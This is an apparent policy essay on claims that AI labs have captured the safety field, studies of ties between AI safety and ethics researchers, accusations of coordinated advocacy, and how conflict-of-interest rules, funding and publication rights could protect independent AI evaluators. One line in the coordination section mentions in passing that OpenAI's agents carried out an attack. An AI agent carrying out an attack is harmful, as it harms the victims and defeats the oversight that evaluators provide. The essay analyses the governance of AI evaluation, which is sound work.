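Some critics say the labs have captured the safety field. A ControlAI adviser thinks evaluators have become the labs' subordinates and help with their public relations. A reader of Transformer who runs a safety programme wrote that Anthropic's founders built ever larger models while implying that they could make them safe, and so were "in effect safety-washing". Another critic, writing for effective altruists, worries about what happens when Anthropic's staff become the field's main donors. The staff would fund the work they believe in without being told to, and few of them believe that Anthropic should stop.

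Others say the safety field is steering governments. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the network's focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy.

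David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, thinks Anthropic is in charge. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of his campaign. Regulatory capture is when a company gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In August 2026 Sacks said government testing of models before release would be a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

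In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued them as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI suspected its rivals might be funding the groups, and that its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest.

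A third group of critics is more concerned with who is left out than with who is in charge. Celia Ford argued in Transformer that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual ecosystem and "shed academia's baggage — and, perhaps, some of its strengths". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which gathered experts' views on research with human participants, says that safety fellowships train junior researchers well but reflect the field's "methodological insularity".

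These critics name different beneficiaries: the labs in general, Anthropic, OpenAI's competitors, or a few rich donors. More than one could be right, since a donor might influence Congress while a lab influences an evaluator. But their accusations don't add up to a single case against the field, because a safety group that takes orders from the labs is not also giving them orders.

### How closely connected the researchers are

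The best measurements of who works with whom cover the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that studies present harms such as biased hiring software. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these.

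They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the two fields counts once in the overall total but also once in each field's total. On these figures, about 47 of every 100 collaborations would be between two safety authors, 36 between two ethics authors, and 17 between one of each. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one.

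The split is therefore real, but narrower than it sounds. The three percentages fit together only if the calculation leaves out "mixed" authors, whose papers contained keywords from both fields. Mixed authors make up 51% of the authors in the network. Some of them may have used only one or two terms from the other field, but there would be fewer of them if researchers in the two fields mostly ignored each other's work.

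Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific authors rather than the divide between the fields. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

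The study provides little evidence about the circle that Politico and Sacks have in mind. It counts 9,634 authors who wrote only about safety, while the 2025 count found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety. Most of the 9,634 presumably study topics such as making image classifiers more reliable, and may never have met anyone from Open Philanthropy. The study also leaves out preprints and labs' own reports, where people in the smaller circle publish much of their work.

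In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) came closer to sampling that circle by drawing some of their safety papers from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each of 3,536 safety and ethics papers dealt with the other field's positions, and 95.4% fell into a category they call disengagement. Ethics papers were at least as closed to safety as safety papers were to ethics. 75% of ethics papers ignored the other field completely, compared with 60% of safety papers. Ethics papers were also more than four times as likely to reject the other field's whole approach, although only 1.5% did so.

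There are two reasons for caution about the 95.4%. The researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. They also didn't measure another pair of neighbouring fields for comparison. A paper on sparse autoencoders has no particular reason to discuss facial recognition, just as most papers on heart surgery don't discuss health insurance.

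Neither study measures ties between labs and nonprofits, which matter most to those who say that one side has captured the other. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) uses a method that could. It finds that academics and company researchers write AI papers together far less often than they would if authors mixed at random. The same comparison for safety papers, with nonprofits and evaluators as separate groups, would show whether these groups work together unusually often in safety research. The joint paper on monitoring models' reasoning suggests that they might, but it is one famous paper, and nobody seems to have made the comparison.

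For now, the claim of close connection rests on named cases, which are convincing for the people at the top. Politico found that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, was also a trustee of Anthropic and had earlier run a Georgetown University think tank that got $97 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants. It is unknown how many junior researchers have ties like these.

### Where safety researchers disagree

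People in AI safety agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which is unsurprising because few would choose the work if they thought there was no danger. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to reason in the same way.

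Organizations that agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

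The next attempt was SB 53, the transparency and whistleblower law that Encode helped to draft and that took effect in January 2026. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, says OpenAI wrote to Newsom to try to "gut" the bill by exempting any company that worked with the federal government on evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports both his claim and the response of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who said the company hadn't opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. Whichever account is right, Encode and OpenAI weren't working from the same plan.

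An earlier dispute over whether companies should need a government licence to build advanced AI counts against the view that people in the field speak for the labs. Raji expected licences to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, but the labs' leaders disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", as Politico reported.

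Anthropic also lost some support in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped what many people had taken as a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The company argued that pausing alone would give less careful rivals the lead. Some effective altruists, who are often assumed to be Anthropic's allies, publicly criticised the change.

People in AI safety disagree most about whether to stop developing more powerful AI. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, Joe Benton would accept a limit on the pace of development, and Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic, a frontier lab. An adviser to ControlAI has told donors to stop funding METR and Apollo. If they did, many other safety advocates would lose their jobs.

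Still, these people mostly disagree about remedies. None of them thinks AI risk is overblown, or that Congress should deal with biased software first, and someone who holds either view is likely to meet them as an outsider. But one of Transformer's readers pointed out that the *AI 2027* team had worked closely with the researchers who argue that AI is a "normal technology" and will change the world slowly. More work of that kind would be better evidence of open-mindedness than more arguments about a pause.

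### What would prove coordination

Documents could show that people are secretly acting together in a way that shared employers and donors can't. An investigator would look for an email in which a donor told a nonprofit what to conclude, a grant agreement that made funding depend on a policy position, or a lab's plan to use safety groups against its competitors. She would also need to show that the aim was somebody's profit or power, since people who share a sincere belief often work together too.

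The most suggestive document so far is an email that Politico obtained. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent a detailed proposal for AI licensing to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research that month. RAND said the proposal wasn't final and that funders had no influence on its work.

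The email proves that a well-connected researcher lobbied in private, but not that Open Philanthropy or a lab had asked him to. Omidyar's groups also had no obvious reason to keep a secret for Open Philanthropy, so it would have been odd to tell them about a secret plan.

Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". This is hard to reconcile with Horizon's statement that it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Open Philanthropy also said in the document that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates to share a particular worldview. A funder that wants candidates interested in its subject influences who becomes a fellow, but not necessarily what fellows say.

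Safety groups also coordinate openly. In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, 1,300 employees of American labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, provided what the campaign called "organizational support". The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats this as part of a "premeditated effort". Much of its evidence is past jobs, shared donors and timing. It notes, for example, that one of Guidelight's leaders has had an account on an effective altruism forum since 2015 and gave a talk at a conference in 2016. These facts show that he belongs to the movement, which he evidently hasn't hidden, but not that anyone planned the campaign before the attack.

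Campaign money gives more reason for suspicion. Public First Action is a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards and doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave it $20 million on condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections. Public First Action also passed at least $5.5 million from other, anonymous donors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising. Jan Leike of Anthropic gave to the PACs directly, under his own name. A lab, some of its safety staff and outside researchers are paying for the same political work, and voters can't identify all the donors.

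These details come from Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, which criticises the secrecy. Transformer's publisher shares at least one donor with the field, so the article is slight evidence against the idea that safety money buys friendly coverage. OpenAI isn't part of this effort. A separate group, Build American AI, campaigns for the policies OpenAI favours, and it doesn't disclose its donors either.

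Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted the most detailed accusation. In *Follow the Power*, amuseonx points out that the Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 one evening, 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread. Calvin, Daniel Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, all professional advocates, shared the thread with comments within the next 15 minutes. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $516,000 for Calvin's employer and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's. Jaan Tallinn, who backs the fund, was an early investor in Anthropic.

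The timing shows that someone had briefed the Journal. Coxon may also have had professional help, since Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, says that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. The speed of the three advocates' posts is less revealing, because the Journal's story had been public for about half an hour by the time the last of them posted. Anyone who followed AI news for a living could have seen it and looked for the thread.

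It's harder to see how Anthropic's investors gained. Coxon attacked the company ten weeks before it sold shares to the public. Sacks could answer that public fear helps Anthropic get the regulation it wants, but that would mean accepting a large, certain embarrassment for an uncertain benefit. amuseonx concedes the main point: "No document shows Tallinn directing a post."

A similar gap weakens a claim about METR that spread widely in September 2026. Kevin Bass, a Substack author, argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Coefficient Giving, which supports METR, which then reviews Anthropic favourably. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated this without checking it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares hadn't gone to his organisation. Even if money did follow that route, it would show that Moskovitz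 had an interest in favourable reviews, not that he had asked for any. METR's reviews also haven't all been favourable.

OpenAI could seek documents in ways that journalists can't. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, the company asked Calvin for all his private communications about SB 53, and for information about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. Calvin says Musk has never funded Encode or spoken to it. The Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, got a nearly identical demand. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, joked that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk paid him, he would have replied "man I wish". OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything showing that Musk or a competitor directed these groups. This is only modest evidence that no such document exists, because some recipients may have handed over very little.

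The subpoenas caused disagreement inside OpenAI too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk.

Who benefits from a law depends largely on how it is written. Suppose complying with a new rule costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but it would bankrupt a start-up that earns $5 million. If the rule covers both, the lab gains an advantage, as Sacks and Raji fear. If it exempts small companies, only the lab pays, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Politico in 2023 about rules for the most advanced models. Several of SB 53's duties apply only to the largest developers, so it is a poor example of a law that protects them from start-ups.

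In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz offers another argument against a capture plot. He says that labs, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking publicly about extinction, which would make little sense if they wanted to spread fear. This isn't decisive, because a company might want only its chief executive to deliver the message, but it does explain why so many of the people who give these warnings have to resign first.

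### Close ties without a plot

Small fields are tightly connected. If each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count knew 100 of the others, chosen at random, any two of them would share an average of about nine acquaintances. In a field of 100,000 people who each knew 100 colleagues, two people would usually share none. The size of the field alone may therefore explain why an evaluator and a lab employee have several acquaintances in common.

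A shared worry also leads people to the same employers. Someone who wanted to work full-time on AI risk in 2016 could choose from a few nonprofits, a couple of labs and some university groups, and had one large funder to apply to. Similarly, in Washington, supporters and critics of the Horizon fellowship both told Politico that it had grown because so few congressional staff understood the technology.

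Some of Transformer's readers thought Ford's complaint was out of date. They pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had run a £15 million grant scheme and a conference to draw in academics, that most MATS fellows publish at mainstream conferences, and that BlueDot advertises its courses on LinkedIn. One argued that every fast-moving field is an insular bubble, and that trying to open it up would ruin it. That seems too strong, since *Mind the Gap!* found that plenty of researchers already publish in both AI safety and AI ethics.

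A field can become narrow without anybody planning it. Suppose most grant reviewers learned the subject in the same few fellowships. They will, in good faith, give higher marks to work that resembles what they were taught. Applicants notice what gets funded and propose more of it, and some of them later become reviewers. A sociologist with a good idea about how people misuse chatbots might be politely turned down because her project is a less natural fit.

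Cost may explain part of the same pattern. *Studying People to Study AI* estimates that a purely computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A funder that wanted only to maximize the number of papers would choose computational work even if it had no personal ties to the field.

A narrow range of advice does the most harm when lawmakers have little attention to give. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress tends to act once on a technology and then lose interest. If advisers who worry mainly about extinction hold most of the advisory positions, they could crowd out other problems even if each of them gives honest advice. Disclosing their funding would help senators judge the advice they get, but senators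 still wouldn't know which problems it leaves out.

The critic who worries about donations from Anthropic's staff predicts that, if the worry is justified, within about five years money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of safety nonprofits' funding, and groups that call for binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. The critic will admit to being wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and safety groups' findings lead to binding restrictions on Anthropic.

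These are useful predictions, although slow growth could also mean that donors of every kind found a group's campaigns ineffective. A stronger test would compare what the same organisations recommended before and after they took the money. That would require a record of their positions from before spring 2027, when most of Anthropic's staff can start giving their shares away.

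## Which rules would protect evaluators' independence?

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that AI evaluators still had no uniform set of rules in September 2026. Evaluators write their own policies on conflicts of interest, and labs choose which evaluators get access. Fairly ordinary situations test these policies, such as when an evaluator asks a new recruit to assess the lab she left two weeks ago, or when a lab offers a job to someone halfway through assessing it.

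### What the published rules cover

METR summarises its conflict policy on its website and links to the full text. Apollo Research has published four norms, which it describes as part of an internal policy. According to Clubic, Anthropic's October 2026 criteria for evaluators are expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. A group of evaluators has written an open letter on embedded assessment. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the general rules for British civil servants apply to its staff, though it may have stricter rules of its own.

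| Text | Shares | Past jobs | Future jobs | Family ties | Payment | Disclosure of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Donations only, apart from a small European contract; none from lab employees | In the report, for any conflict METR can't remove |
| Apollo Research's norms | Anyone with a financial interest stays off the evaluation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Fee can't depend on the result; no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Not mentioned |
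| Anthropic's criteria | Evaluators shouldn't hold any in the company they assess | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No financial dependence on the company | Unclear |
| Evaluators' open letter | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No other significant business with the lab | Unclear |
| UK civil service rules | Staff declare shares that their job could affect | Unclear | Some staff need permission, for up to two years after leaving | Staff declare relevant shares that close family own | Taxpayers pay | To the department |

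METR's full policy may cover more than the summary in the table. Apollo has published only part of its policy, and its published norms don't cover whether an employee could assess the lab where her husband works.

The rules are clearest on shares, but even there they have gaps. Apollo and Anthropic consider only shares in the company under assessment. A former OpenAI researcher could therefore assess Anthropic even if most of her savings were in OpenAI shares, which might rise on bad news about its main rival. METR bans gifts from lab employees, but the wording on its website doesn't mention former employees, who may own just as much stock. Banning all shareholdings would go too far, because it would exclude anyone whose pension fund owns a little Alphabet stock. A sensible rule would cover direct holdings in any frontier lab and exempt broad funds.

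Anthropic's wording could also fail to cover shares held by an evaluator's family. Holden Karnofsky's wife owns Anthropic shares worth billions of dollars, but an evaluator in his position could truthfully say that he held none himself. The British rules also cover a spouse's shares.

Anthropic's criterion on payment is hard to reconcile with its decision to pay Accenture. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture is big enough to do without Anthropic's money, so it might pass a test of financial dependence. It would probably fail the open letter's test, which, according to Tom's Guide, covers other significant business with the lab. The letter's test is better here because a large contract can influence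 even a firm that could survive losing it.

OpenAI has said that labs and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, according to Reuters. Disclosures are more useful when they are detailed. When METR summarised its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, it disclosed that it had worked unpaid, that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary, and that METR had approved the final text. Readers therefore know that Anthropic could suggest changes, but not what it changed. A useful disclosure about a former lab employee would give her old job, the date she left and whether she still holds shares in the lab.

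### What auditors and governments require

Financial auditors have had a rule about moves to clients since 2002, when the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. If someone who worked on a listed company's audit becomes its chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer, or takes an equivalent post, Section 206 of the act bars her old firm from beginning another audit of the company until a year after she last worked on one.

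For example, an accountant works on a company's audit until the end of March and becomes its chief financial officer in June. Her old firm can't start the next audit in September, but it could start one the following April. The law lets her take the job, but her move costs the firm money and inconveniences the company, so both have a reason to hesitate.

Section 206 would do very little if lawmakers copied it unchanged for AI, because it covers only top executives, and the evaluators known to have joined labs seem to have gone as researchers. Extending it to every safety job could do harm, because a lab that found METR too critical could disqualify it for a year by hiring one of its evaluators. A listed company can usually find another accounting firm, but labs may have few alternatives. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as turning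 to a handful of small groups.

A better version would restrict the recruit and let her old employer keep evaluating the lab. For a year, the lab would keep her out of its dealings with that evaluator and not let her help prepare any model for tests she had helped write. It could still use her general knowledge of how to test for deception. Outsiders would have trouble checking that the lab kept its promise, but evaluators embedded in the lab could at least ask about it.

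A separate American audit rule covers people who move the other way, from a company to its auditor. They can't take part in or influence an audit of any period when they worked for the company. A similar rule would work well for AI. Researchers shouldn't assess a model they helped build or a safety policy they helped write, however long ago they left the lab.

Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it agree to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators for models that could pose the most serious risks. There are exceptions, including one for a company that searches properly but fails to appoint anyone suitable. This exception is reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but because of it, very strict independence rules could leave some models with no outside evaluation.

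In the White House Accord, companies pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR. The pledge is voluntary and largely lets the companies decide who counts as independent. Anthropic could cite either METR or Accenture to show that it had complied, even though METR takes no money from it and Accenture is a major business partner.

### How the rules handle two cases

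In the first invented case, a researcher leaves Anthropic in mid-November with $3 million in vested shares. Two weeks later, her new employer, an evaluator, asks her to help assess Anthropic. In the second, an evaluator who owns no shares is eight weeks into a 16-week assessment when the lab offers her a job.

| Rule | Researcher who has just left the lab | Evaluator with a job offer |
|---|---|---|
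| METR's summary | METR reduces the conflict if it can and discloses what remains | The same |
| Apollo Research's norms | She stays off the assessment while she has a financial interest | She stays off it only if an offer counts as a financial interest, which the norms don't settle |
| Anthropic's criteria | She shouldn't take part while she holds shares | Unclear, since she holds none yet |
| Evaluators' open letter | The known rule is about firms' business with labs, so it doesn't affect her | The same |
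| UK civil service rules | She declares the shares and her department decides | She may need permission to take the job |
| Section 206 | Doesn't apply to someone who leaves the company for its auditor | Could cost her firm the client later if she took a top post, but doesn't require her to stop now |
| EU code of practice | The company would struggle to call her independent | The same, if she is considering the offer |
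| White House Accord | The lab largely decides whether she is independent | The same |

The researcher in the first case may not be able to sell her shares, which would be the obvious solution. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, and she would probably face similar limits. Even after that, insider-trading law could stop her from selling while she knew something important that investors didn't, and she would keep learning such things if she joined the assessment.

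METR has considered a smaller version of this problem. Its February 2026 description of its confidentiality measures lists betting on public prediction markets among the ways its staff might leak inside knowledge. An evaluator with $3 million in the company is much more tempted than one with $50 on a forecast.

Either Apollo's norms or Anthropic's criteria would keep the researcher off the assessment for months. If she found a legal way to get rid of the shares sooner, Apollo's published norms would apparently let her start the next day, even though she would be judging people she had worked with in November. The audit rule on former employees seems better for this part of the problem. It would let her assess a model that Anthropic began developing after she left, but not one she had worked on.

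METR's summary would allow her to take part if METR judged that it couldn't remove the conflict and disclosed it instead. Letting her take part would be a mistake with a stake this large. Readers would know that she stood to lose money from a harsh report, but they couldn't tell how much milder that had made her report. Disclosure makes more sense for small conflicts, such as having shared an office with one of the lab's engineers five years ago.

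In the second case, METR's summary and Apollo's norms don't plainly require the evaluator to report the offer. METR's description of its confidentiality measures explains in detail how it prevents leaks but doesn't mention staff who leave for a lab. US federal employees have a clearer rule. Once they start negotiating for a job, they generally have to stay out of official decisions that would affect the other employer's finances.

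Evaluators could adopt a similar rule, but it should apply before a formal offer. Credit-rating analysts favoured their future employers before they moved, and an evaluator can start hoping for a job after one friendly conversation. She should tell her manager the first time a job is discussed, whoever raised it. If she wants to pursue the job, she should leave the assessment that day. METR could cut off her access quickly because it already limits each unreleased model's output to the people evaluating that model.

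Her employer would then have to decide what to do with eight weeks of her work. Starting again would waste most of it. Instead, a colleague could recheck the decisions that depended on her judgment, such as which failures she dismissed as flukes, going back to some time before the first conversation. The raw results wouldn't usually need checking, since a job offer can't change what the model wrote.

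An evaluator who immediately turns down a job offer from the lab she is evaluating should be able to carry on, with the offer noted in the report. Otherwise a lab could remove any evaluator it disliked by offering her a job. It would also be odd to punish an evaluator for refusing one. The rule isn't perfect, because she could still change her mind once the report was out.

Such cases may not be rare, because projects can last long enough for an evaluator to receive a job offer before the work ends. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research used data that the company had supplied over about 11 weeks, according to the Associated Press, and Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI.

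### How many people the rules would exclude

Every rule that keeps someone with a conflict of interest off an assessment also deprives the assessment of what they know. That loss matters a lot now because AI systems are so hard to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that testing groups of agents adds many more sources of variation. An impartial team that doesn't understand these problems might miss a serious danger.

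Recusal rules exclude the fewest staff when they are narrow. An evaluator with 50 staff might have ten who left labs in the past year, including four from Anthropic. If recent leavers can't assess their old lab, 46 people can still assess Anthropic and the other four can assess other labs. If recent leavers can't assess any lab, the evaluator loses a fifth of its staff for that work. The narrow rule is clearly better, provided it also covers shareholdings, since a former Anthropic employee who still owned Anthropic stock would have an interest in how OpenAI's models did.

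A recused researcher can still train colleagues, design tests for other labs and explain how companies generally organise their records, as long as she doesn't reveal her old employer's secrets. She shouldn't grade results, edit the conclusions or decide what to leave out. Losing her judgment on one report would hurt a team of six, but much less than losing her completely.

A lab that can approve the members of an assessor's team, as OpenAI often can, could reject a well-informed critic by saying her past made her biased. Evaluators should therefore decide on recusals themselves or ask a neutral body to do it. The lab could still object in writing, and the evaluator could publish the objection with its report.

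Getting rid of shares is usually better than recusal, because it ends the financial conflict and the researcher can still work on the assessment. Someone who can't sell could give the shares irrevocably to a charity with no interest in the assessment, although few people can afford to give away $3 million. It would be easier to settle this before the researcher takes the job. An evaluator could tell people it hires from labs when they would have to sell, and have them assess other companies until then.

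### Cooling-off periods in California

A cooling-off period for people who leave evaluators would be harder to impose than one for people who join them. California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. METR probably couldn't enforce an employment contract that banned staff from joining labs for a year after they left. A promise by a lab not to hire METR's staff would also be legally risky, because agreements between employers not to recruit each other's workers can break antitrust law.

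Section 206 avoids much of this difficulty by limiting what the auditing firm may do rather than where its former employee may work. A restriction on the recruit's duties at the lab should also be easier to defend, because she could still take the job.

Even if a full ban were legal, evaluators might lose more people because of it than they kept. A researcher choosing between METR and Google DeepMind would know that if she joined METR and later wanted to move to a lab, she could have to spend a year out of work first. Some of the best candidates would go straight to the lab. METR could pay people during the year, but at the top of the salary range it has advertised for running evaluations, that would cost about $500,000 for each person who left. METR would do more good by spending the money on hiring someone else to run evaluations.

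The case for a short ban on joining an assessed lab is stronger for the people who decide what a report says. A lead assessor could finish a report in March and start at the lab in April, and nobody outside could tell how long she had been planning the move. Making lead assessors wait six months would affect few people and make the report more credible. But it would probably take a law, or a lab's unilateral promise not to hire them sooner.

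### Who should pay

Evaluators need a stable income before they can afford to turn down a lab's money or train junior staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that even Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

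Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. It argues that philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap but is too unpredictable and small to support the number of evaluators the industry needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that the labs set up, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money.

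Pooling labs' payments for evaluations would weaken any single lab's influence over an evaluator. If OpenAI and four other labs each paid $20 million into a fund, and an independent board chose the evaluators, OpenAI couldn't cancel an evaluator's contract in response to a harsh report. It could leave the fund, but that would be more conspicuous and would hurt every evaluator, including ones it liked.

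The labs as a group would still have power over the fund. If an evaluator found that all five had the same flaw in their monitoring, none would be keen to pay for more research like that. Giving the industry's forum a large role in running the fund would make this worse. A levy required by law, with a board that included no current lab employees, would be safer. The government could also pay directly, though it might have political reasons to go easy on an important industry.

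METR has found that money can't quickly produce experienced evaluators. Pooled funding would help smaller groups more, especially those that depend on one contract at a time. A group that knows it can pay salaries for five years can hire junior researchers and give them time to become useful. It can also recuse someone without losing a client.

None of these funding schemes would give evaluators access to a model. A lab that couldn't withhold payment could still refuse to share its internal records. METR already takes no money from labs, so it would have much the same problem as before.

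### A right to publish

A guaranteed right to publish wouldn't exclude anyone from an assessment, which makes it especially attractive when qualified people are scarce. It also addresses the need for access, which affects evaluators whether or not they have worked at a lab. Some labs' contracts can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to one that Reuters saw. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information labs consider most valuable sometimes also shows how risky a model is.

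METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows why permission to publish isn't enough to protect evaluators' independence. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without the public finding out. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

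Those are respectable reasons to leave something out of a report, but METR mentions only unflattering claims, so it's less clear whether it applied the same standard to flattering ones. METR stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

A useful right to publish would therefore also have to let the evaluator say that a lab withdrew, refused a request or removed evidence, even if she couldn't reveal the evidence itself. METR asked for some of this in October 2026, when, according to Reuters, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A publication deadline would help too, because a lab that can't veto a report may still be able to delay it until after a launch.

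METR's work at Anthropic suggests that these rights have some value even when a lab withholds a lot. Despite the redactions to its study of the company's research, METR could conclude that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", the Associated Press reports. Without a right to state its conclusion, METR might have had to choose between publishing a vague report and publishing nothing.

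Evaluators should not publish everything. Detailed instructions for getting past a lab's safeguards could help criminals, and a lab has a fair claim to protect designs it spent years developing. A lab could name a few kinds of secret in advance, as Anthropic has done with METR, and an outside arbitrator could settle disputes within a week or two. The arbitrator would need to understand the technology and have no stake in any lab, so finding one might be difficult. But one arbitrator could serve many evaluators, so this would use up far fewer of the scarce qualified people than excluding every former lab employee would.
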